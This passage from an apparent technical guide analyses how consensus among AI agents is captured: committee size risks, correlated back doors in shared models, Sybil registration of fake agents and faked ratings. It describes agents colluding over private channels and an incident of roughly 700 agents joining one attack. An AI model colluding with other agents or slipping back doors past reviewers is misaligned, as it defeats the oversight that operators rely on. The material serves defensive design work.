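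Reshuffling adds risk because every new committee gives the attacker another chance at a majority. Dang and colleagues move members a few at a time so that the system can keep working. With ten committees of 80 and six members moved at a time, each committee passes through about twelve intermediate line-ups. The risk for one committee during one reshuffle is then around one in 100,000, roughly twelve times the risk of a single draw.

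### How repeated draws add up

A system with a standing group draws its members only once. If 21 agents decide every case and p is 0.2, there is a 0.10% chance that adversaries control all the decisions; otherwise they control none. If the system instead draws a new committee of 21 from a large group for each case, adversaries control 0.10% of the decisions on average, but over thousands of cases they are almost certain to control some. Redrawing may suit a group whose errors average out or are easy to reverse. Where one approved back door is enough to ruin the project, the operator should consider the chance that adversaries control even one decision.

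If each draw has a risk x of capture, the chance of at least one capture in T independent draws is 1 − (1 − x)^T, which is at most Tx. For the committee of seven reviewers, x is 4.9%, so the chance of at least one capture is 63% over 20 changes and 99.3% over 100, even though the four adversaries are a minority of the full group of thirteen.

An operator can also work backwards from an acceptable total risk to a committee size by dividing that risk by the number of draws. Suppose a system will make 1,000 decisions, the operator accepts a 1% chance of any capture, and p is 0.2 in a large group. The risk per draw can then be at most one in 100,000, which requires an odd-sized committee of at least 41 members. A single decision at 1% risk would require only 13, so making 1,000 times as many decisions requires a committee only about three times as large.

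Skipping this calculation can lead to committees that are far too small. *Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for federated learning without a central server. In every round, one committee of members checks the others' updates and votes on which to accept, and another combines the accepted updates. A member's chance of selection is proportional to its stake, a score it earns by contributing to the training. The paper uses the binomial sum to find the smallest committee whose risk of an adversarial majority is below a chosen limit. If adversaries hold 30% of the stake and the limit is 1%, the committee needs 26 members.

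Shayan and colleagues chose the 1% limit because their experiments lasted 100 rounds, but the limit applies to each draw. A committee of 26 has a 0.94% risk per draw, which gives a 61% chance of at least one capture in 100 rounds. Keeping the risk across all 100 rounds below 1% would take a committee of 74.

The binomial sum overstates the risk here, as Shayan and colleagues point out, because no member can sit twice on the same committee. If 30 of 100 members are adversarial and all have equal stakes, the hypergeometric formula gives a committee of 26 a 0.28% chance of an adversarial majority per draw, or a 24% chance of at least one in 100 rounds. An update needs signatures from a majority of the committee, so 13 adversaries out of 26 can also block honest updates by withholding theirs. By the binomial sum, the chance of at least 13 is 2.6% per draw. Biscotti's experiments used three verifiers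 by default, and adversaries with 30% of the stake would hold a majority on a committee of that size in 21.6% of draws.

Committees that work at the same time add to the risk just as successive committees do. Mozeika and colleagues show that committee size must grow with the logarithm of the number of committees to keep the total risk constant. With 25% adversaries, each tenfold increase in the number of committees requires about 133 more members per committee if the threshold is one third, and about 16 more if it is one half. They also find that treating the number of adversaries as random gives a higher risk than fixing it at the same average, so an operator who knows only the average share can use the simpler binomial figures as a cautious estimate.

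### How many clients to draw in each training round

In federated learning, the server may draw a committee hundreds of times while training a single model. Allouah and colleagues analyse this case for servers that use robust aggregation. They want the adversaries to stay below half of the committee in every one of T rounds, with an overall confidence of c. It is enough for the server to draw

m = ln(4T / (1 − c)) / D(1/2, p) + 2

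clients per round, with the fraction rounded up before adding 2. The formula combines the two steps above. It divides the permitted risk, 1 − c, among the T rounds and then uses the exponential bound to find a committee size that meets the result. The 4 and the 2 allow for the fact that the number of adversaries in a committee has to be a whole number.

| Adversarial share (p) | Clients per round for 500 rounds at 99% confidence |
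|---|---|
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |

Allouah and colleagues used the figure of 26 in an experiment with 150 clients, 15 of them adversarial. The other figures come from the same formula. If the formula gives a number larger than the group, the server has to include every client in every round, so selection is no longer random. The number of rounds matters much less than the adversarial share. For 1,500 rounds with 10% adversaries, Allouah and colleagues calculate 29 clients, only three more than for 500 rounds.

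Because the formula rests on an upper bound, smaller committees may also work. But Allouah and colleagues prove that if the server samples clients at random from a large group, and the committee is smaller than a certain constant fraction of the size the formula gives, the confidence drops below c whatever aggregation rule the server uses.

In the paper's experiment with 30 adversaries among 150 clients, training failed below 30 clients per round, while the formula requires 57. For smaller sizes, the hypergeometric formula shows that with 10 clients per round, adversaries make up at least half of the committee in 2.8% of rounds, or about 14 of the 500. The chance that this happens at least once during training is 43% with 20 clients per round and 1.3% with 30.

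An adversarial majority may not explain every failure at committee sizes just below 30. Robust aggregation is already weak when adversaries are just short of half the committee, so those rounds can also do damage. But a single bad round early in training might not ruin the final model.

Enlarging a committee that is already big enough to avoid an adversarial majority can still improve the model, because the server has to set its aggregation rule to tolerate the most adversaries expected in any round. With 26 clients per round and 10% adversaries, a committee has 2.6 adversaries on average, but Allouah and colleagues had to set the rule to tolerate 11, or 42% of the committee. The lasting error in the trained model is proportional to this tolerated fraction. In a larger committee, the share of adversaries in the worst round is closer to the average, so the server can lower the tolerated fraction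 and reduce the error.

The gain tapers off as the tolerated fraction approaches p. Suppose there are 1,000 clients, 20% of them adversarial, and 500 rounds of training. By the formulas, 57 clients per round are enough for training to work, and 186 bring the error within a constant factor of the best that any method of this kind can guarantee. Drawing more than 186 adds communication and brings little benefit, whereas in training without adversaries extra clients keep reducing the main source of error. Since the tolerated fraction can't safely go below p, choosing clients can reduce the error much further only by admitting fewer adversaries to the pool in the first place.

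## Allowing for agents that turn adversarial together

The calculations so far assume that each agent turns adversarial independently of the others. This assumption often fails in practice because agents have parts in common. Several may run on the same language model, so a back door planted in that model during training reaches all of them. They may also share a system prompt (an agent's standing instructions), read data from the same supplier, or depend on the same flawed software library. If one company runs several agents, an attacker who steals its password can take them all over at once.

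In the extreme case, every member is a copy of one model, and p is the chance that this model is compromised. Either all the members are adversarial or none are, so the chance of an adversarial majority is p at every group size. At p = 0.2, the risk is 20% for 21 copies and 0.10% for 21 independent members. Running several copies can still cancel out random errors, but it doesn't protect against a flaw they all share.

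### Why the risk stops falling as the group grows

Most groups fall somewhere between fully independent agents and identical copies, and the correlation r measures where. If one member is adversarial, the chance that any given other member is adversarial rises from p to p + r(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and r = 1/6, it rises from one in five to one in three.

The beta-binomial model is a standard way to account for agents turning adversarial together. It first draws a probability x for the whole group from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Given x, each agent is adversarial with probability x, independently of the others. The average of x is p = a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two agents is r = 1/(a + b + 1).

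Taking a = 1 and b = 4 gives p = 0.2 and r = 1/6. Low shares are the most likely, and the chance that x exceeds any given value t is (1 − t)^4. For these parameters, the chance that at least k of n members are adversarial is

(n − k + 1)(n − k + 2)(n − k + 3)(n − k + 4) / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)].

For five members and a majority of three, this is (3 × 4 × 5 × 6) / (6 × 7 × 8 × 9), or 11.9%. The table compares larger groups with the same average share.

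| Members | Independent (r = 0) | Correlated (r = 1/6) | Identical copies (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.9% | 20% |
| 21 | 0.10% | 7.9% | 20% |
| 101 | Under one in a billion | 6.6% | 20% |
| No limit | 0 | 6.25% | 20% |

As the group grows, the fraction of adversarial members approaches x. There is a (1/2)^4 chance, or 6.25%, that x is above one half, and in that case adding members from the same source makes an adversarial majority more likely. Expanding the group from 21 members to 101 therefore reduces the risk by only 1.3 percentage points.

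Even a weak correlation raises the risk substantially. With p still at 0.2 but r at 1/21, or about 0.05, a group of 21 has a 1.7% risk, about seventeen times the risk with independent members, and the risk never falls below 0.22% at any group size. With r at 1/11, the risk is 4.0% for 21 members and at least 2.0% for any group size.

The error rate of multi-model voting has a similar floor when the members are honest but mistaken. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives each language model a hidden score that depends partly on a shared cause, and a model errs when its score falls below a cut-off. If each model errs 20% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the majority's error rate approaches 11.7%, rather than zero, as the number of models grows.

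Correlation does not raise the risk under every decision rule. These are the figures for the earlier group of thirteen at p = 0.2:

| Rule | Adversaries that 13 members can bear | Risk if independent | Risk if r = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 94.5% | 76.5% |
| Bulyan | 2 | 49.8% | 42.1% |
| Byzantine agreement without signatures | 4 | 9.9% | 20.8% |
| Krum | 5 | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| Simple majority, median or trimmed mean | 6 | 0.7% | 8.8% |

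The average number of adversaries is 2.6 in both columns. Correlation concentrates them in fewer groups, so more groups have none and more have many. This lowers the risk for a rule that fails at the first adversary and raises it for a rule that fails only when there are seven, so the rules that looked safest are hurt the most.

### Why p and r do not settle the risk

Two sources of agents can have the same average share of adversarial agents and the same correlation but very different risks of an adversarial majority. Suppose a flaw has a 4% chance of making every member adversarial, and otherwise each member is independently adversarial with probability 1/6. Then p is again 0.2 and r is again 1/6, but the risk approaches 4% as the group grows.

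Or suppose that the adversarial share is one third in 60% of cases and zero in the rest. This also gives p = 0.2 and r = 1/6, yet the risk of an adversarial majority falls towards zero as the group grows, because the share never exceeds one half. In the worst case with the same p and r, the share is just above one half in nearly 23% of cases, so a large group has an adversarial majority about that often.

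The beta distribution's floor of 6.25% is therefore an illustration, and operators should not infer such a floor from a measured correlation. Directly estimating the chance that one cause turns enough members to reach the capture threshold is more useful. If nine of thirteen reviewers run on the same model, and there is a 2% chance that someone has planted a back door in it, the risk of capture is at least 2%, regardless of the other four reviewers.

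### Counting blocks instead of heads

A block is a set of members that would probably turn adversarial together, such as all agents built on one model family or run by one company. Suppose the thirteen reviewers come from five model families. Family A supplies five of them, B and C three each, and D and E one each. Each family has a 20% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and all the reviewers in a compromised family vote the same way.

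To find the risk, the operator adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of families that hold at least seven votes. Family A reaches seven votes with B or C, or with both D and E. Without A, the attacker needs B, C and at least one of the small families. The total risk is 8.9%, compared with 0.7% when agents are counted individually.

The next two members can raise or lower that figure, depending on where they come from:

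| Group | Risk counted by heads | Risk counted by blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The original 13 | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| 13 plus two more from family A | 0.4% | 11.9% |
| 13 plus one each from two new families | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| One vote for each of the original five families | – | 5.8% |

Adding two more copies of A brings that family to seven of fifteen votes, so it can then form a majority with any one of the other families. An operator who looks only at the number of agents would conclude that the risk had fallen, when it had risen by a third. Giving each family a single vote lowers the risk more than adding two new families does, and it requires no new agents.

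Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested this kind of voting on 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, with five from a single family. In the main test, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. On 2.5% of the questions, the best single model was right but ordinary voting, weighted by each model's accuracy, chose a wrong answer. Voting first within each family and then between families answered 26% of these correctly, but its accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on the far more numerous questions that the best model and the majority both got right.

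According to Bugaud, family voting should do better when errors are more alike within families than between them, the families differ in size, and every family is right more than half the time. The last condition matters for security because a hostile family with one member has as much voting weight as a reliable family with five. In one of the three tests, a version that gave stronger families more weight still lost 0.6 points, because the largest family was also the best at reading text in images.

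Agents can also be grouped into blocks by features other than model family. Thirteen agents on thirteen different models form a single block if one company runs them all. The operator of the consensus can list the blocks separately for each thing that members share, such as the base model, company, prompt or data supplier, and check whether the largest block on any list reaches the capture threshold. The risks from different lists can't simply be added, because each agent appears on every list, but if a block reaches the threshold, the total risk is at least the chance that this block turns adversarial.

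Public labels may miss some blocks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

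In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure is zero when models agree only as often as would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. It rises as models become more capable, so replacing old agents with better ones may make the agents in a group more alike.

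Researchers often express such findings as the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r here is the correlation between errors. This is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated ones. As n grows, it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

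The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority of nine independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

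Some items are harder than others, and that alone makes errors coincide. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the items by how much the 100 people disagreed, but the grouping explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Disagreement between people may be a poor guide to which items are hard for language models, so difficulty could explain more of the gap.

Other tasks give a similar picture:

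| Study | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 9 models are worth 2.2 independent votes |
| Bugaud | Questions about images | 17 models are worth about 2.9, by a different formula |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates | 30 answers from different models are worth 1.65 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Legal questions | Models that fail a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time |

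In the legal test, a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference in correlation between models from the same family and those from different families. This conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues and of Bugaud, and may be due to the small models or the task. If the finding holds more widely, choosing agents from many families will reduce correlation less than expected.

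Repeated answers from one model can be even more alike, because a model often returns to the same wrong answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between such answers on reasoning tasks.

Putting the effective number of votes into the binomial sum can understate the risk of an adversarial majority. With r = 1/6, a group of 21 has an effective number of 4.8. Five independent members would have a 5.8% risk, but the beta-binomial model gives the group of 21 a risk of 7.9%. The results differ because the formula for the effective number matches the spread of the vote, while the risk depends on how often the vote goes to an extreme.

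### Correlated error is not correlated malice

These studies measured honest mistakes, not how often agents turn adversarial together. Two models may misread the same legal question because they learned from the same texts, but an attacker who controls one doesn't necessarily control the other. An attacker who holds the passwords to two models can turn both adversarial, even if their mistakes are quite different. An operator therefore has no grounds for using 0.391 as r when calculating the adversarial share.

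The calculation of how honest members vote should include correlated mistakes. In the earlier example, two colluders among thirteen reviewers had just over a 5% chance of winning when honest members were right 80% of the time and erred independently. If the mistakes instead follow the beta-binomial model with r = 1/6, the chance rises to 15.4%, because honest members are more often wrong at the same time.

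Models that make similar errors may also be vulnerable to the same attacks. If two models overlook the same kind of flaw in a program, a back door designed to get past one is more likely to get past the other. This is a plausible inference from the error studies, but a direct test would be to have both models review a program containing the same back door.

For malice, the operator has to estimate the correlation r from what the members share and try a range of values. If the risk is acceptable at r = 0 but not at r = 0.05, the decision depends on an assumption of independence that the operator probably cannot prove. In that case, making the group more varied helps more than making it bigger. An admission filter that favours agents resembling the rest of the group makes it less varied.

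### Does collusion get harder as a group grows?

The calculations count every adversarial member as a colluder, as if coordination took no effort. If adversaries in a large group find it hard to act together, the figures overstate the risk.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that many diverse AI systems collude poorly, and that collusion among question-answering systems can readily be avoided, even if those systems are far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI.

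Admitting more agents could make a majority plot harder to keep secret. Suppose a plot fails if any colluder reports it, and each colluder stays silent with probability 0.95. A majority plot needs seven colluders in a group of thirteen and 51 in a group of 101, so the chance that all of them stay silent falls from 70% to 7%. But this again assumes that the colluders act independently. If they are copies of one model that reason alike, they may all stay silent or all report, and the chance of silence is 95% in both groups. Drexler's case therefore depends on the agents' diversity at least as much as on their number.

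Critics reply that highly capable agents could predict one another's choices and cooperate without exchanging messages. If so, even diverse agents might keep colluding whenever they all gain from it. The disagreement is about whether designers can arrange goals, information and rewards so that some agents do better by exposing the collusion. Experiments with present systems cannot settle this for much more capable ones.

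Experiments with people offer some support for the idea that collusion is harder in larger groups. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001), participants played firms that each chose how much to produce, and a larger total output lowered the price. They could collude by all producing less. There was some collusion with two firms. With three, output was usually at the level expected from firms that each pursue their own profit, and with four or five, there was never collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth later extended the game to 1,200 periods. Pairs of firms gradually began to collude, but no market with four firms became permanently collusive.

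These results apply only partly to a voting group. A firm that breaks a production agreement gains sales at the others' expense, so the agreement needs nearly every firm to comply. In a group of thirteen reviewers, seven colluders are enough to outvote the other six. AI agents in a working group can also usually communicate, whereas *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews earlier work in which several of the effects of market size appeared when the firms could not.

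Larger groups also contain more possible coalitions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes a test for dangerous combinations of permissions. For example, one agent might approve access to a secret file that a second agent can then read, while a chain of messages or shared files lets one of them influence the other. Adding agents to a group can create new pairs like this, and Parisel proves that it cannot remove existing ones.

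The result covers what agents could do with their permissions, but not how likely they are to do it. It also does not show that adding agents makes a majority vote riskier. The binomial sum already includes every possible coalition, and it still falls as n grows when members are independent and p is below one half. The number of coalitions matters more when a small, fixed number of colluders is enough to do the damage. Thirteen agents form 78 pairs, and 21 form 210. If any colluding pair were enough, and each pair had an independent 1% chance of colluding, the risk would rise from 54% with 13 agents to 88% with 21.

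There is weak evidence that agents coordinate without being told to. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two ordinary agents in a cooperative team a private channel during tasks that included scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and moving hospital patients. With 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates compared with runs where everyone used one public channel. This rose to 15 of 19 when the prompt told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

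A gain in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the private channel made a difference, because chance would produce a gain in about half of them. Fifteen of 19 is much harder to explain by chance, but those pairs had instructions to favour themselves. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Most of their teams consisted of copies of one model, so the experiments do not show whether a mixed team would coordinate less.

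The same experiments suggest that an agent's role can matter more than the number of colluders. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably got what they wanted, while pairs from ordinary departments often failed. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each reduced collusion significantly.

Outside such experiments, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined a single attack in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). All of those agents belonged to one company, OpenAI, so the case is a warning about large groups of similar agents but doesn't settle Drexler's claim about diverse ones.

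An operator should therefore not assume that a large group has a lower risk of collusion. It is safer to treat each block of similar agents as a single decision-maker and to count agents separately only where they differ in model, operator and incentives. Restricting private channels can make it harder for blocks to coordinate, but it doesn't stop copies of an agent from reaching the same decision without communicating.

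## Allowing for attackers who enter extra agents

The calculations so far assume that the source of the agents has a fixed adversarial share. An attacker who can register new agents can change that share after the operator has measured it. If anyone can register a code reviewer for free, an attacker who faces seven honest reviewers can register eight of their own and win every vote. This is the Sybil attack mentioned earlier, which Douceur described in *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

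### How one attacker poses as many

Douceur asked how a computer can tell whether two distant applicants are different participants when it receives only messages from them. A trusted authority can vouch that they are. Without one, the computer has to set a task that a single participant could not do twice.

The task might be a puzzle. The computer sends each applicant a random number, and the applicant has to find other numbers that a fixed formula can scramble with it to give a result ending in a certain number of zeros. Finding them takes many attempts, but the computer can check them with one calculation. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest applicant with the least computing power, so an attacker with a hundred times as much can solve it for a hundred identities.

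If applicants can solve a one-minute puzzle whenever they like, one ordinary machine can collect 1,440 identities a day. To prevent this, all applicants have to solve their puzzles at the same time. A storage test avoids the problem by requiring each member to keep a large block of random data and produce excerpts from it at intervals. However, this uses up most of the storage that honest members need for their work.

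Existing members could instead vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for it, three colluding members can admit any number of invented ones. Even a lone attacker with one ordinary machine can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. With twelve honest members, for example, the attacker can pass the tests of three under one name, then reuse the machine to pass the tests of the next three under another name, and so on until it has four identities, each vouched for by three honest members.

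Douceur concludes that a large system with no central authority cannot realistically meet the conditions for keeping such attacks out. An authorised group has an operator who can act as the authority, but this only helps if the operator checks who is behind each agent. An operator who accepts any working email address relies on email providers to limit the number of accounts. Douceur warns that this kind of indirect protection can disappear when someone changes the underlying service for unrelated reasons.

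### What a majority costs

Suppose a group has h honest agents and each agent an attacker enters costs c. The attacker needs h + 1 agents for a majority, which costs (h + 1) × c.

| Honest members | Cost at 10 cents per place | Cost at $5,000 per place |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | $1.40 | $70,000 |
| 130 | $13.10 | $655,000 |
| 1,300 | $130.10 | $6,505,000 |

The attacker's cost rises only in proportion to the number of honest members. This is much weaker protection than in the fixed-probability model, where the risk falls exponentially as the group grows. If control of the vote is worth $100,000 to the attacker, 20 honest members make the attack unprofitable at $5,000 per place, but about a million are needed at 10 cents per place.

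Under other decision rules, an attacker can need fewer agents. Where members exchange unsigned messages without a trusted counter, seven attackers can defeat a consensus of thirteen honest members, half the fourteen needed for a majority. Mistakes by honest members also reduce the number needed. If honest members are right 80% of the time, the attacker can expect to outvote thirteen of them with eight agents.

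### How open admission changes the adversarial share

Suppose an operator has vetted five reviewers, and each has a 1% chance of being adversarial. The chance that at least three are adversarial is about 1 in 100,000. The operator then opens admission, and 16 unvetted agents join, each with a 50% chance of being adversarial. The expected adversarial share of the 21 members is only 38%, but the chance of an adversarial majority has risen to about 11%.

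The earlier finding that a larger group is safer when p is below one half depends on p staying the same as the group grows, but here the newcomers have raised it from 1% to 38%. To find the risk, the operator calculates one binomial distribution for the vetted agents and another for the unvetted ones, then adds the probabilities of all combinations with at least eleven adversaries. Most of the 11% risk comes from cases in which all five vetted agents are honest and at least eleven of the newcomers are adversaries.

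| Unvetted agents added to five vetted ones | Expected adversarial share | Risk if each newcomer has a 50% chance of being adversarial | Risk if one attacker holds all the new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.001% | – |
| 2 | 15% | 0.025% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.33% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 28% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 16 | 38% | 11% | 100% |
| 100 | 48% | 31% | 100% |

When entering an agent costs little, the last column is safer to use, because the 50% figure describes past applicants and an attacker can send new ones. An operator who wants outside reviewers can keep them to fewer than half of the group, or require a majority of the vetted agents as well as a majority of the whole group. Under the second rule, a back door needs the votes of at least three vetted agents, so if honest agents always spot it, the risk of approving one stays at or below 1 in 100,000. The outside reviewers could still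 block good changes.

### Ways to price or cap entry

The operator can raise the price of a place or limit how many places one participant may hold. In the table, an agent's owner is the person or company that runs it.

| Measure | What it assumes | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing puzzle | Attackers have little more computing power than honest members, and everyone takes the test at once | Owners of slow machines |
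| Deposit, or "stake" | The operator can prove misbehaviour and keep the money | Honest owners with little capital |
| Checks on people or organisations | False and stolen identities are hard to obtain | Applicants without documents or with a need for privacy, and the staff who do the checks |
| One vote per owner | The operator can find out who runs each agent | Honest owners with several different agents |

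A deposit costs an attacker much less than its face value if the operator returns it. At 5% annual interest, tying up $5,000 for a month costs about $21, so the fourteen places needed to outvote thirteen honest members cost about $290. The full $70,000 is at risk only if the operator can show that an agent cheated, which is difficult in code review because a vote for a back door may look like an honest mistake.

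Some systems make voting weight proportional to the deposit. An attacker then gains no voting weight by splitting $70,000 among fourteen identities instead of depositing it all under one. However, a single rich participant can control the group without creating false identities.

Checking people or organisations makes each new identity more expensive to fake. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for an authority to ensure that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is costly and slow in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities, since an attacker can take over a genuine member's account without being checked.

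A limit of one vote per owner depends on such checks, because otherwise an attacker can register each agent under a new owner's name. With good checks, an attacker who faces thirteen honest owners needs fourteen false ones for a majority. If the limit is three votes per owner and each honest owner runs one agent, five false owners are enough. The one-vote limit also keeps one company's agents from forming a bloc.

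### Identity for AI agents

Some systems use biometric data or social connections to check that each account belongs to a different human. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that neither approach works for AI agents, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. It suggests statements from the agent's owner, deposits, and "fingerprints" that identify the underlying model as possible substitutes. No current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct in the sense needed for voting. Fingerprints alone would not be enough, since two honest companies may use the same model and one attacker may use several.

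Checking each agent's credentials is not enough to keep out an attacker's extra agents either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat a swarm of agents in which every identity is individually valid. The check shows that an agent is registered, but the operator also needs to know how many agents the same owner has registered.

That number can be large. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. If those people ran all the agents, each had 88 on average. In a vote with one ballot per agent, a few of them could have outvoted many others, though running many agents is not in itself an attack.

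Giving newcomers little influence helps only if their number is limited. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a shared knowledge base for agents in which each new identity has a small minimum weight, so an attacker's influence grows in proportion to the number of its identities. If a newcomer has one hundredth of the weight of an established member, 1,301 newcomers outweigh thirteen established members, and a script can create that many. The system makes newcomers wait before they gain more influence, but the paper describes this as a weak barrier to a patient attacker. It recommends limiting how fast identities can appear and charging each owner for registration.

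Attackers can also fake a good reputation. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, and its software stops an agent's registered owner from rating that agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the owner can avoid this restriction by opening and funding a new account. The study looked for reviewers funded from a common source. After it removed the ratings flagged as Sybil feedback, many agents had no valid ratings left. An operator who admits agents based on these ratings may therefore be relying on reviews written by the agents' owners.

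Comparing agents' reports cannot reliably show which agents are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) observes that identical reports may come from separate observations, while very different reports may be reworkings of a single one. Two honest reviewers may run the same test and find the same bug, and one attacker can word the same false claim in ten different ways. Knowing where each report came from is therefore more useful than measuring how similar the reports are.

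### Attackers who wait for the draw

Instead of entering extra agents, an attacker may wait until the system has drawn a committee and then bribe its members or break into their accounts. Suppose a committee of seven, drawn from thirteen honest reviewers, decides each change, and the attacker has the means to corrupt any four reviewers. If the system announces the committee well before the vote, the attacker can corrupt four of the seven and win every time. If the attacker has to choose its targets before the draw, the chance that all four are drawn is 4.9%, as calculated earlier. With 1,300 reviewers, the chance is below one in a billion. A large group therefore protects well against this attack, but only if the attacker does not learn who is on the committee in time to corrupt them.

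One solution is to draw the committee just before it votes. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues consider needs several rounds to corrupt its targets, so it would be too slow to corrupt the committee before the vote.

The system can also keep the draw secret. Each member combines a public random number with its own secret key to get a lottery number, and those whose numbers fall below a cut-off are on the committee. Nobody else can work out a member's number, but the member can prove what it is. Each committee member sends this proof with its vote, so the attacker learns that a member was on the committee only after that member has voted.

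Members must register their keys before the random number appears. Otherwise, an attacker could keep generating new keys until enough of them won places. Secret selection is also harder to use when agents negotiate over several rounds, because each member reveals itself with its first message. The system would need to draw a new committee for each round.

Neither method stops an attack that reaches whichever agents are drawn, such as an instruction hidden in the submitted code.

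### A rule under which extra agents do not help

Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024), in *Game of Coding*, propose a rule under which attackers gain nothing from entering extra agents as long as at least one agent is honest. The rule depends on the attackers wanting the group to produce a result.

A collector asks several agents for a number that it cannot calculate itself. Because the calculation is approximate, an honest answer may be wrong by up to Δ in either direction. The collector announces a tolerance η of at least 2 in advance. If the highest and lowest answers are no more than ηΔ apart, it accepts the answers and uses the midpoint of those two as its estimate. Otherwise, it rejects all the answers.

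The attackers benefit from a larger error, but they also benefit from having their answers accepted, perhaps because the system pays for accepted answers. This gives them a reason to stay fairly close to the honest answer.

Suppose the true value is 0, Δ is 1, η is 4, and the only honest agent answers 0.5. If one attacker answers 4, the gap is 3.5, so the collector accepts and estimates 2.25. If 99 attackers all answer 4, the estimate is still 2.25, whereas the average would be 3.97 and the median would be 4. The attackers would weaken their attack by also supplying the lowest answer. If one of them answered 0 while the rest still answered 4, the estimate would fall to 2.

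Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that, with one honest agent, the collector's best tolerance and the payoffs to both sides are the same for any number of attackers. A single attacker can still do considerable harm. In a later tutorial, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) give an example in which an honest answer is never wrong by more than 1. With its best tolerance, 6.75, the collector accepts the answers 81% of the time, and its estimate is typically wrong by about 3.2. With the strictest tolerance, 2, the typical error falls to about 1.4, but the collector accepts only 37% of the time. In another example, where the two sides' aims conflict more, the collector ends up accepting nothing.

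The result also depends on what the attackers want. If they only want to stop the system, one absurd answer is enough to make the collector reject everything. To choose the best tolerance, the collector has to know how the attackers weigh error against acceptance. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) says that assuming this knowledge is often unrealistic. The tutorial describes how a collector can instead try different tolerances and observe how often it accepts the answers. This works if the attackers respond only to the current tolerance, but attackers who plan ahead might behave differently during the trial to mislead the collector.

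The tutorial reports a case in which the collector did worse with multiple honest agents than with one. This happened because the collector sets its tolerance for the worst case of one honest agent, while the attackers know the real number and adapt to it.

The theorem assumes that the attackers' payoff depends only on the error and the chance of acceptance. If the system pays for each accepted answer separately, attackers still earn more by adding identities. The rule also does not apply to code review, because there is no midpoint between "approve" and "reject".

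### How large a share attackers hold in practice

In federated learning, extra adversarial clients help the attacker, so the risk depends on how many it can realistically control. Research papers often assume that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of all clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that the figure for phone-based systems is at most about 0.1% if the attacker can only feed false data to the training software, and at most about 0.01% if it has to break into phones and alter their updates.

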